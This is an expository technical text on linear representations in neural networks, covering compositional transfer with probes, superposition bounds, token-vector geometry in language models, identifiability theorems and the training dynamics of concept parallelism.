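A transfer test for two concepts has only eight cases, because there are four combinations to leave out and two probes to train each time. In the four-point example, the red circle is at (−1, −5), the red square at (1, −1), the blue circle at (−1, 5) and the blue square at (1, 1). If the red circle is left out, the blue circle is the only circle in the training data, and the blue square is the square nearest to it. The shape probe's boundary passes through their midpoint, (0, 3), and its score is 0.2x − 0.4(y − 3), which is −1 for the blue circle and 1 for the blue square. The red circle scores 3, so the probe confidently classifies it as a square.

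Additivity alone does not guarantee transfer to unseen combinations. Suppose the red circle is at (0, 0), the red square at (2, 0), the blue circle at (1, 1) and the blue square at (3, 1). The shape shift is (2, 0) in both colours and the colour shift is (1, 1) for both shapes, so the affine relation holds exactly, but the shifts are only 45° apart. If the blue circle is missing from the training data, the shortest segment between the shapes joins (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the shape probe's boundary is x = 1 and the blue circle lies on it. The shortest segment between the colours joins (2, 0) to (3, 1), so the colour probe's boundary is x + y = 3 and the blue circle is misclassified as red.

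A rectangle, such as (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), gives the boundaries x = 1 and y = 0.5 whichever corner is missing. The predictions for the missing combination are as follows:

| Left out | Four-point example | Slanted parallelogram | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | shape wrong | both right | both right |
| red square | colour wrong | shape tied, colour wrong | both right |
| blue circle | shape wrong | shape tied, colour wrong | both right |
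| blue square | colour wrong | both right | both right |

Transfer fails on the slanted parallelogram even though good probes exist for it. A shape probe trained on all four corners has the boundary x − y = 1, which classifies every figure correctly. A learner that assumed additivity could find the same boundary from three corners by computing the missing blue circle as (0, 0) + (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1) and then fitting the probe to all four. For k concepts with n values each, Uselis and colleagues show that 1 + k(n − 1) suitably chosen combinations are enough to reconstruct the rest. With three concepts of ten values each, that is 28 combinations out of 1,000.

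Gradient descent does not perform this reconstruction. It maximizes the margin in Euclidean distance, so the angle between the shifts affects the result. If a linear map made the two shifts perpendicular, the parallelogram would become a rectangle and the same training procedure would succeed. The orthogonality in the theorem therefore comes from the learning rule and its measure of distance, and additive structure can be useful for transfer even when the shifts are not orthogonal.

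### How much depends on exact stability

Correct transfer by itself does not force the activations into a box. For a parallelogram with shape shift a and colour shift b, the method above gives the right answer in all eight cases exactly when

|a·b| < ½ min(‖a‖², ‖b‖²).

If the shifts have equal length, any angle between 60° and 120° will do.

Transfer can also succeed without exact additivity. Suppose the red circle and square are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the blue circle and square are at (0, 2) and (2.5, 2). The affine relation fails by (0.5, 0), yet the probes classify the missing combination correctly in all eight cases. This arrangement violates only stability. The shape boundary is x = 1 if either blue figure is missing but x = 1.25 if the red square is missing, so an activation at (1.1, 1) would be classified as a square with the first boundary and as a circle with the second.

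The counterexamples that Uselis and colleagues use to defend stability require only that some probes classify the whole grid correctly. Sums of per-concept vectors then explain as little as 32% of the variation in the activations. This requirement is too weak to show what happens when transfer is perfect and stability is only approximate. The paper calls stability an idealisation and leaves approximate versions to future work, so it does not establish how far the activations of a network that transfers well can depart from a box. The example with the displaced corner suggests that moderate departures do no harm when the margins are wide.

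Exact stability would also require every picture of the same combination to have the same activation. Suppose the training set may contain any one picture of each combination it covers. Then the activations of any four pictures, one from each combination, must form a rectangle. Three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth, so replacing one picture of a blue square with another cannot change the activation. Real activations vary with size, position and other details, so a network can satisfy the requirement only approximately.

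### How many dimensions a full grid needs

Divisibility alone gives a lower limit on the size of the layer. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts with two values have eight combinations. At least one combination therefore has no region of its own, wherever the lines lie. In general, k flat boundaries divide d-dimensional space into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

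regions, which is fewer than 2^k whenever d is less than k. A layer whose linear probes can read k freely combining concepts must therefore have at least k dimensions.

The limit does not rise with the number of values per concept. To see why, put concept i on coordinate i, so that z(c) = (c₁, …, c_k), and give value j of that concept the score

2j·c_i − j² = c_i² − (j − c_i)².

The score is highest when j equals c_i, so ten sizes and ten shades of grey can share a plane, and linear probes can identify each of the hundred combinations. Uselis and colleagues show that if each probe must give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent, the layer needs 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, except for one special choice of the two scores. For ten concepts with ten values each, that is 91 dimensions instead of 10.

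They also measured how close training comes to the limit. They optimized the activations and probes together, without training a network, for up to ten concepts with up to 96 values each. With ordinary cross-entropy, about k dimensions were usually enough for 99% accuracy. A loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about 2k. With either loss, forcing all vectors to have length 1 added roughly one dimension.

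### Superposition

The limit of k dimensions applies to concepts that combine freely, where every combination has to be readable. Many features of text don't combine this way, because any one passage contains very few of them. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, relies on this. The feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up some signal from others, but this interference stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

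Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, illustrate the trade-off. Each feature is either absent or present with value 1, and its reading is the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If one feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If two are present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A threshold of 0.25 identifies the features correctly in both cases, and also when none is present. If all three are present, the vectors cancel, so every reading is 0 and the threshold wrongly marks all three absent. Seven of the eight combinations therefore work, which is the maximum because the three thresholds correspond to three lines, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

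How far this can go is the subject of work by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They write the activation as a sum over m features,

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where z_i is the value of feature i and a_i its direction. They call this linear representation. Linear accessibility is the further condition that for each feature some probe vector b_i makes b_i·f differ from z_i by less than a tolerance ε. Elhage and colleagues had treated the second condition as a consequence of the first, since a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction. Garg and colleagues show that the two conditions need different numbers of dimensions. With k now standing for the largest number of features active at once, the requirements grow as follows:

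| Decoder | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| any method | k log(m/k) is enough |
| linear probes | k² log m is enough, and (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

These expressions omit constant factors. The result for arbitrary decoders comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements.

The construction for linear probes uses random directions. If every pair of directions has a dot product below ε/k, then k active features together add less than ε to any reading. For m features, random d-dimensional vectors with entries ±1/√d meet this condition when d is about 4(k/ε)² ln m. A million features, with ten active at once and a tolerance of 0.5, need about 22,000 dimensions. Increasing the total to a trillion features would only double that number. Doubling the number of active features would quadruple it.

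The lower bound holds because a layer with too few dimensions must have some probe that picks up noticeable interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, and an input with exactly those features active pushes the probe's reading past the tolerance. Adding a threshold or a standard activation function to the probe does not change the bound's order of growth. However, the bound applies to the worst possible input. With random directions, the contributions from a typical set of active features partly cancel, and by the usual estimate about 2k ln m/ε² dimensions are enough for most inputs. In the example with a million features, that is about 1,100, well within the size of current models.

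Reading feature i accurately requires its probe b_i to be nearly perpendicular to the direction a_j of every other feature, but the feature directions need not be nearly perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which all the feature directions are almost parallel and each probe is almost perpendicular to the feature it reads. The slanted parallelogram is a small example. The probe vector (0.5, −0.5) has a dot product of 1 with the shape shift (2, 0) and 0 with the colour shift (1, 1), so it reads shape perfectly although the shifts are 45° apart. If probes and feature directions must all have length close to 1 and the tolerance is small, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular to each other.

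Superposition is compatible with additive structure, because the activation is still a sum of one vector per active feature. But these vectors cannot all be exactly orthogonal, since d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal vectors. The box theorem therefore cannot apply to all the features of a layer in superposition. But its requirements are for a complete grid of feature combinations, and a layer that never has to represent most combinations need not meet them.

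In a grid the concepts are given in advance, but with sparse features it is also unclear which features to choose. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from the same sum, with few non-zero values and none negative, and compares the set of features to a dictionary. Informally, it shows that if a dictionary has one word fewer and still describes every situation perfectly, it must use twice as many words for some situation. On this account, sparsity helps determine which vectors count as features.

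### Values, readouts and encoders

The box theorem covers concepts with two values, but it extends to larger grids if its requirements hold for every choice of two values per concept. Each of the smaller grids is then a box, so the shift between any two colours is the same for every shape. The whole grid is therefore additive, and differences between colours are perpendicular to differences between shapes. The colours can be arranged in any way relative to one another, such as on a line or around a circle. However, a classifier for ten colours normally compares all ten at once, and the proof does not cover that kind of training. For this case, Uselis and colleagues show that suitable probes can be constructed if the structure is additive and the values are linearly separable, but they do not show that gradient descent will find them.

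The assumption of a linear readout fits most classifiers, because they end in a linear step. Any nonlinear layers before that step count as part of the network that produces the activations, so the theorem applies to the last of these layers and leaves the earlier ones unconstrained. The readout must be restricted in some way, because a sufficiently flexible one could memorise the label of every distinct activation, whatever the geometry.

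The assumption that the network is fixed has larger consequences. In the theorem, only the probes are retrained, and the activations of unseen combinations are already set. In practice, developers train the network once, on one dataset, and that training also determines those activations. The theorem therefore describes the geometry that stable transfer would need, but doesn't explain why training should produce it. Pretrained image models have this geometry only in part.

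The runs with freely adjustable activations used standard losses, with no separate reward for transfer to unseen combinations. Even so, in most settings, sums of per-concept vectors explained at least 70% of the variation in the activations. Directions for different concepts were also closer to perpendicular than directions within one concept, and this tendency strengthened as the number of concepts grew. Because there was no network between the inputs and the activations, this partial structure must have come from the loss, the linear probes and the optimisation procedure.

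## What cross-entropy and next-token prediction contribute

The runs with freely adjustable activations used cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Language models minimise the same loss when they learn to predict the next token. Their last step is linear, like the probes in those runs. Simple algebra shows what this combination implies for the last layer.

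### Log-odds and token vectors

A language model has one vector for every token in its vocabulary and compares these vectors with its final activation. Let the context vector z(x) be the activation after the last layer at the end of a text x, and let the token vector g(y) be the vector for token y. The softmax function turns their dot products into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(z(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(z(x)·g(y′)),

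where the sum runs over all tokens y′. This sum cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = z(x)·[g(y₁) − g(y₀)].

The log-odds of one token against another are linear in the context vector. The last step therefore contains a linear probe for every pair of tokens. For example, a flat boundary separates the context vectors that make "queen" more likely than "king" from those that make "king" more likely. This holds even for an untrained network, because it follows from the form of the output.

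The algebra alone does not relate the probe for "king" and "queen" to the one for the French words "roi" and "reine". Suppose, however, that the four token vectors form a parallelogram, so that g(queen) − g(king) = g(reine) − g(roi). Then for every text

P(queen | x) / P(king | x) = P(reine | x) / P(roi | x).

In other words, if the next word is one of these four, its gender and language are statistically independent, whatever the text. Conversely, if the context vectors span the space, independence in every text implies a parallelogram, by the same argument as for GloVe. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version: two token differences are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when one log-ratio is a fixed multiple of the other in every context. A multiple of 1 gives the parallelogram, and any other positive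 multiple gives the subspace version of the linear representation hypothesis.

There is no obvious reason for real text to satisfy such an independence condition exactly. The masculine French article "le" makes "roi" far more likely than "reine" to come next. Independence would require "le" to raise the odds of "king" over "queen" by the same factor in the rare case that an English word follows.

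### Two directions for one concept

Park and colleagues base their account of concept directions on the log-odds formula. They specify a concept by counterfactual pairs, outputs that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, as with gender and language. English versus French is not causally separable from English versus Russian, because a word cannot be both French and Russian.

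If the subspace version holds for the token vectors, every counterfactual difference for a concept W is a positive multiple of one direction g_W. The log-odds within any pair are then α z(x)·g_W by the log-odds formula, where the positive number α depends on the pair. A linear probe with weights g_W therefore works for all pairs.

Changing the concept requires a direction among the context vectors instead. Park and colleagues define it through pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which should differ in their predictions about gender and agree on every separable concept. If the differences between such context vectors share a direction z_W, it must satisfy

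z_W·g_W > 0 and z_W·g_Z = 0 for every concept Z separable from W.

Adding c·z_W to a context vector therefore raises the log-odds for W in proportion to c and leaves those for Z unchanged.

The slanted parallelogram from the previous section shows that z_W and g_W can differ. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The gender shift is (2, 0) and the language shift is (1, 1). A context vector of (0, 0) gives each word a probability of 25%. Adding (1, 0), which points along the gender shift, raises the log-odds of the female words by 2, but it also raises those of the French words by 1, so the probability of a French word goes from 50% to 73%. Adding (1, −1) instead still raises the log-odds of the female words by 2 but leaves the probability of a French word at 50%.

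### The causal inner product

The training loss does not favour any particular angles between token-vector differences, because it depends only on the next-token probabilities. These probabilities stay the same if we replace every token vector g(y) with A g(y) + β and multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, where A is any invertible matrix and β is the same for all tokens, even though the angles can change.

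Park and colleagues resolve this by choosing an inner product under which separable concepts are orthogonal. They write the inner product of g_W and g_Z as g_W·M g_Z, where M is a symmetric matrix. If this is zero for every Z separable from W, then M g_W meets the two conditions for z_W, so multiplying by M converts the direction used to measure a concept into the direction used to change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* builds on the corresponding change of coordinates, which puts both kinds of vector in one space where the ordinary dot product serves as this inner product.

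Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If someone draws a word uniformly from the list of tokens and it turns out to be French, this should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors, Cov(g)⁻¹, is a suitable M. In the example with four words,

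Cov(g) = [1.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25] and Cov(g)⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 5],

with semicolons between rows. The inverse turns the gender shift (2, 0) into (2, −2), which is the correct direction for changing gender alone, and the calculation used only the positions of the words. It has the same form as the best probe Σ⁻¹d for two noisy classes, because a context vector acts on token vectors as a probe's weights act on activations.

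The assumption determines M except for one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1, without a principle for choosing that value.

### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional token vectors. They used 27 concepts, most of them from BATS, with between 4 and 63 counterfactual pairs each. For each pair, they estimated the concept direction from the other pairs and projected the difference between that pair's vectors onto it. For 26 concepts, these differences aligned with the direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

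This result is compatible with the poor analogy scores of older word vectors on BATS, because this test is easier than the analogy task. A pair supports a concept direction if it aligns better than random pairs, even if the difference between its two vectors is far from parallel to the other pairs' differences. The test also excluded every word that the model splits into several tokens.

Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, but random directions in so many dimensions would be too, so the exceptions are more informative. Verb forms had sizeable inner products with one another, as did pairs of languages. Capitalisation overlapped with every change of language except French to Spanish, possibly because those two languages have similar capitalisation rules.

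The ordinary dot product also gave small values for most separable concepts in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. It did worse on the difference between common and rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In a second model, Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the dot product did not. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them.

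"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests measurement by applying the direction from French to Spanish words to context vectors from French and Spanish Wikipedia pages. That direction distinguished the two languages, but the gender direction did not. The paper tests intervention by adding multiples of Cov(g)⁻¹g_W to the context vectors of 15 texts that "king" should follow. Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" without changing those of "King" against "king".

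Adding a vector v to any context vector changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by v·[g(queen) − g(king)]. This change is the same for every text, so the 15 texts are not independent tests of these log-odds. The most likely word, however, does depend on the text. After "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely word, but after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest additions put "woman" first and "queen" second.

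### How training can produce parallel differences

The log-odds formula does not explain why training would create concept directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) studies this question in a simplified model of text. The model has several yes-or-no concepts, which may depend on one another, and each token stands for a different combination of their values. A text fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The text affects the next token only through the concepts it fixes.

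The network in this theory is just two lookup tables, with one adjustable vector for each kind of text and one for each token. Jiang and colleagues first consider texts that leave a concept open. Suppose the model assigns the same log-odds k to gender in all of them, whatever the other properties of the word. Then

z(x)·[g(queen) − g(king)] = k = z(x)·[g(woman) − g(man)]

for every such text x. As with GloVe, the two gender shifts must therefore be equal within the space that these context vectors span, which gives a parallelogram there. Gender has constant log-odds if, for example, all the concepts are independent.

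When the two values are equally likely, k is zero, so the shifts have no component in this space and the result is empty. The assumption also covers words that the text rules out. In the simplified model, a text about royalty gives "man" and "woman" zero probability, so the data don't determine the ratio between their probabilities, but the theorem requires the network to produce the correct ratio.

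Jiang and colleagues themselves regard matching log-odds in every context as a strict condition. In their simulations linear structure appeared even when they chose the dependencies between concepts and the probabilities at random. They therefore looked for a second cause in gradient descent, using texts that settle the concept. Let z_f be the context vector of a text that implies a female word and z_m that of a text that implies a male one. After the first text "king" should have probability 0, and after the second "queen" should. With Δ = g(queen) − g(king), the corresponding part of the loss is

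exp(−Δ·z_f) + exp(Δ·z_m).

This is a classification problem with Δ as the weights of a linear probe and the two context vectors as its training examples. If z_f and z_m do not point in the same direction, gradient descent turns Δ towards the maximum-margin direction, as it did for the probes in the proof of the box theorem. The difference g(woman) − g(man) has the same two training examples and turns towards the same direction, so the cosine between it and Δ tends to 1.

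However, the differences need not become equal. Every update to Δ is a combination of z_f and z_m, so any part of the starting value perpendicular to both stays unchanged. The cosine approaches 1 only because the common part keeps growing in length, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The theorem also assumes that the context vectors are fixed and applies to one part of the loss by itself, while real training changes both kinds of vector at once.

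Jiang and colleagues also find that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, even though the loss does not favour any particular angle. This agrees with the measurements on LLaMA-2 but not with those on Gemma-2B, so the tendency evidently does not prevail in every model.

### Two models with the same predictions

Another line of theory asks how much of a model's geometry its predictions determine. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that if two models of the same dimension always give the same probabilities, a linear map relates their representations, provided that a diversity condition holds. Let z and g belong to the first model and z′ and g′ to the second, and choose a reference token y₀. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every text x and token y

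z(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = z′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)].

In d dimensions, diversity means that the token differences g(y) − g(y₀) span all d dimensions and that the context vectors z(x) do too. Choose d tokens with linearly independent differences, and make these differences the rows of a matrix L. Let L′ contain the differences for the same tokens in the second model. The equation then becomes L z(x) = L′z′(x), and because L has an inverse,

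z(x) = B z′(x), with B = L⁻¹L′.

The matrix B must also be invertible, since otherwise the vectors z(x) could not span d dimensions. Substituting B z′(x) for z(x) in the first equation shows that the inverse transpose of B maps the second model's token differences to the first's. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this same transformation, which leaves softmax unchanged. The theorem shows that under diversity this is the only freedom that remains.

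Invertible linear maps preserve linear separability, affine relations and a common direction for a concept. They can change lengths, angles and any parallelism score other than 1 or −1. They can turn a rectangle into a slanted parallelogram, so the orthogonal shifts in the box theorem cannot follow from predictions alone. Yao and colleagues distinguish versions of the linear hypothesis by which representations each version treats as the same. For claims about next-token predictions, this theorem determines which representations those are.

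The diversity condition requires more tokens than dimensions. LLaMA-2 has almost eight times as many, so it can meet the condition. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional last layer cannot, because the differences between its class vectors span at most nine dimensions.

### All equivalent models or none

Without diversity, parts of the context vectors have no effect on predictions and can take any value. Suppose that all token differences lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, and that four context vectors form a parallelogram in that plane. Setting their third coordinate to 1 for one pair of opposite corners and to −1 for the other pair adds an interaction term and breaks the affine relation without changing any prediction.

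Marconato and colleagues extend the theorem to this case and to models of different dimensions. They project each model's context and token vectors onto the subspaces that contribute to the dot products. Two models make the same predictions if and only if invertible linear maps relate these projections in a way that preserves the dot products. If two models make the same predictions, their subspaces therefore have the same dimension, even if one model has a much larger last layer.

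They then use this result to study when a model's answer to a question depends linearly on its representation of the text before the question. Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and q the question "Is the text written in English?". Suppose that appending the question acts on the context vector as an affine map,

z(s followed by q) = C z(s) + a,

at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are then

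[g(yes) − g(no)]·[C z(s) + a],

which is linear in z(s). A linear probe can therefore read the answer from the context vector before the question appears. This extends the log-odds formula from the next token to properties of the text that the model may never put into words, but only if the affine map exists.

Marconato and colleagues prove that this property holds in all models with the same predictions or in none, provided it involves only the subspaces that affect predictions. This theorem and the one by Roeder and co-workers show that an explanation of such properties has to start from the predicted probabilities, but neither shows that any model has linear structure. For example, if a concept lies on a curve in one model, it lies on a linearly transformed copy of that curve in every model that is equivalent in Roeder and co-workers' sense. Marconato and colleagues point out that the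 differences between token vectors of meaningless strings could also be parallel, and suggest that they are parallel for meaningful words because of regularities in human writing.

Trained models meet the assumptions only approximately. Two models trained on the same text agree exactly only if both reach the true distribution, which a fixed number of dimensions may make impossible. Softmax also gives every continuation some probability, so it cannot exactly match real text, where some continuations never occur. Because the proof inverts the matrix L, a small difference in log-odds can correspond to a large difference between context vectors if the rows of L are nearly dependent. The theorems also assume a shared vocabulary. Even so, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) reports that Roeder and co-workers found linear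 relationships between models trained on different datasets.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

A linear relation between two models does not connect either of them to properties of the world. Reizinger and colleagues establish such a connection under assumptions about how the data arise. They assume that each input x is generated from a vector of underlying factors s, a point on a sphere, and that different factors always give different inputs. Each class c has a central point v_c on the sphere, and the factors of its members are distributed around v_c with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·s), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster.

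If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of one class against another as

κ s·(v_c − v_c′).

A classifier with class vectors w_c and final activation z(x) produces log-odds of z(x)·(w_c − w_c′). At the lowest possible cross-entropy, these must equal the true log-odds. The argument for two models that make identical predictions then applies, with the process that generated the data in place of the second model. If the classes are numerous and spread out enough, z(x) is a linear function of the factors s. The network therefore represents all the factors linearly, including variation within a class, even though it was trained only on class labels.

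The proof starts with a task in which each training example is its own class and the network has to recognise altered copies of it. Ordinary classification is a special case with different labels. In both tasks, the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed density, which already makes the true log-odds linear in the factors s. The theorem doesn't cover factors that have no influence on the class probabilities or properties that depend nonlinearly on s.

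Reizinger and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, a benchmark with known factors, and photographs. For the photographs, Lee and colleagues report that linear probes on the second-to-last layers of two standard image models predicted attributes such as an object's size or position significantly better than chance. This agrees with the theory but is much weaker than the complete linear recovery the theorem predicts.

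### Similar neighbours in different models

Models can also learn similar representations when they share neither a task nor a type of input. For example, an image's nearest neighbours in an image model tend to correspond to its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and the overlap tends to grow as models improve. The theorem by Roeder and co-workers does not explain this, because the models have no common output distribution and an arbitrary linear map can change which points are neighbours.

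Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trace the similarity to a shared relation between objects and their attributes. They model each activation as a sparse weighted sum like the one Garg and colleagues use, with one vector per attribute, plus noise. If the attribute vectors are nearly orthogonal and the noise is small, two activations have a large dot product when their objects share many attributes. Objects then have similar close neighbours across models, but larger distances can differ because each model has its own attribute vectors and weights.

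To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learnt vectors. The resulting lists of active features were typically more similar across models than the original activations. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common English words than on rare ones, and the trend suggested noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency. These results support the proposed sum, but it remains an assumption of the theory.

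### Last-layer theory and middle-layer findings

The theorems about next-token prediction concern the activation just before the softmax step. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, and Jiang and colleagues' lookup tables have none. Many experiments, however, find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probes and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and declined towards the end. Linear information about places and times levelled off about halfway through the network. A study of six properties, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, found probes and steering most effective at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The nonlinear arrangements in Lee and colleagues' survey came most often from the last layer.

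Part of this contrast may come from the choice of concepts. The last-layer studies mostly used pairs of words, such as singular and plural, while the middle-layer studies used broader properties of a text. This choice cannot explain the whole contrast, because several studies examined the same property across the layers of one model.

The proofs do not carry over to middle layers, because predictions constrain the geometry there much less. Inserting an invertible nonlinear map after a middle layer and its inverse before the next would leave the predictions unchanged, but could turn parallelograms in that layer into arbitrary quadrilaterals. Real layers can carry out only some such maps, so the architecture and the training procedure may still favour linear structure. An explanation of linear structure in the middle layers has to draw on one or both.

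The last activation has to determine the next token, while middle layers can also hold information that the model needs for later words. A property such as the sentiment of a review may matter little for predicting a next word like "the", so it could plausibly become harder to read near the last layer. This does not explain why its earlier representation should be linear. Skean and co-workers used information theory, geometry and stability to explain why middle layers often provide better representations, but Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why linear representations are more common in those layers.

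Henighan and Olah suggested early on that networks tend to form representations that let later steps retrieve information easily. Lee and colleagues call this idea largely speculative. Merullo and colleagues offered more direct evidence in 2025. They tested whether an affine map could turn a middle-layer activation for a subject into the final representation of a related object. The map worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast in models that had learnt both relations well, so a lack of knowledge does not explain it. It is still unknown whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear relation, and whether other factors contribute.

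## How concept directions line up during training

A real network's parallelism score can change a lot during training. Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. The score for shape did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. To explain such changes, they followed the score throughout training in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

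### A network with an exact solution

In this linear network, a matrix W turns each input x into an activation z = Wx, and a second matrix, the readout, turns z into the output. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but it would learn differently. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that even one hidden layer makes the learning problem non-convex, so deep linear networks serve as a tractable model of how depth affects learning. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived exact solutions for the training dynamics of these networks, which approximated simulations of nonlinear networks reasonably well.

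In the model of Yang and colleagues, circles and squares in red and blue are equally common. The average inputs for the four combinations split into an overall mean, a shape part r_S, a colour part r_C and an interaction part r_SC, just as class means do. The target outputs split in the same way. The model assumes that the parts are perpendicular to one another. The noise ratio then compares the interaction with the shape signal:

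v = ‖r_SC‖² / ‖r_S‖².

Because the parts are perpendicular, the parallelism score depends only on this ratio:

α = (1 − v) / (1 + v).

In the earlier four-point example, v = 4, so α = −0.6. Inputs, targets and activations each have their own noise ratio. The data determine the input ratio, v_x, and the target ratio, v_y, which stay fixed, while the activation ratio changes during training.

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large readout weights. A further assumption is that the readout is always the best one for the current activations, as if it learned much faster than W. Each part of the activations then grows independently of the others. If a is the squared length of one part, multiplied by a constant that depends on the penalty, then

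da/dt = 2k·a / (1 + a)²,

where k is proportional to the squared length of that part in the inputs times its squared length in the targets. A weak part grows exponentially, at the rate 2k. Growth slows as a increases, because the readout can already predict most of what that part contributes to the targets. It never stops, since larger activations allow smaller readout weights and so a smaller penalty.

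### The final score and the effect of depth

Late in training, a is approximately 2√(kt). The ratio of the interaction to the shape part therefore approaches √(k_SC/k_S), which equals √(v_x v_y), and the parallelism score approaches

α_final = (1 − √(v_x v_y)) / (1 + √(v_x v_y)).

The score reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction part. Otherwise it settles below 1, however long training lasts. For example, v_x = 0.5 gives the inputs a score of 0.33, and v_y = 0.02 gives the targets a score of 0.96. The square root of the product of v_x and v_y is 0.1, so the activations end with a score of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82.

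More hidden layers bring the activations closer to the targets. With L hidden layers, the noise ratio of the last one approaches

v_x^(1/(L+1)) · v_y^(L/(L+1)).

Six layers reduce the noise ratio to 0.032 in the example, which raises the score to 0.94. This formula assumes that every layer amplifies a given part by the same factor. Yang and colleagues show that this remains true throughout training if it is true at the start. Each layer then multiplies the noise ratio by the same number, here about 0.63, and the scores from the first layer to the sixth are 0.52, 0.67, 0.78, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.94. Adding more layers would bring the last layer's score closer to 0.96 but never above it.

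If the targets are less parallel than the inputs, extra depth lowers the score. In both cases the score moves steadily in one direction from layer to layer. The model therefore cannot explain why some studies of language models find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

### Why small initial weights lead to overshoot

The square root in the final formula appears only late in training. Early on, the shape part grows at the rate 2k_S and the interaction at the rate 2k_SC. In the example, k_SC is 1% of k_S, so the shape part can become thousands of times stronger while the interaction barely changes. The shape part then grows more slowly, but the interaction is still small enough to grow exponentially. It catches up until it is 0.1 times as strong as the shape part.

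Suppose a starts at 0.001 for shape and 0.0005 for the interaction, with time scaled so that k_S = 1. The score starts at 0.33, passes 0.95 at time 1.5, and peaks at 0.9998 around time 34. It stays above 0.95 until about time 530, then falls slowly towards 0.82. With starting values a thousand times smaller, it stays above 0.95 until about time 960. If a instead starts at 1 and 0.5, the score peaks at only 0.90.

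Yang and colleagues prove that when v_x v_y is between 0 and 1 and the score starts below its final value, the score always overshoots that value, and smaller initial weights give a higher peak. As the initial weights shrink towards zero, the peak approaches 1, and the time spent near it grows with the logarithm of one over the initial strength. Very large initial weights produce almost no overshoot. A score near 1 at the end of a training run is therefore weak evidence about the final value, because the run may have stopped on the plateau.

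The theory assumes that the readout is always optimal, so it is unreliable for the earliest steps. In simulations with 12 random starts, ordinary gradient descent first had to learn a readout, and the score followed a different path while it did. Later in training, both the loss and the score came close to those of the simplified model.

### One label per concept or one per combination

The choice of labels can determine the geometry. If a network has one output for shape and another for colour, the targets contain no interaction between the two, so v_y = 0. If it has one output for each of the four shape-colour combinations, the target is a vector with a 1 for the correct combination and 0 elsewhere. The shape, colour and interaction parts of these vectors have equal magnitude, so v_y = 1.

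To isolate the effect of the labels, give each combination its own input unit, which makes v_x = 1. W can then place the four class means anywhere. The final formula gives a score of 1 for the first kind of label and 0 for the second:

| | One label per concept | One label per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Class means approach | a square | a regular tetrahedron |
| Final parallelism score | 1 | 0 |
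| Dimensions needed | 2 | 3 |
| Linear probe for "red circle or blue square" | fails | works |

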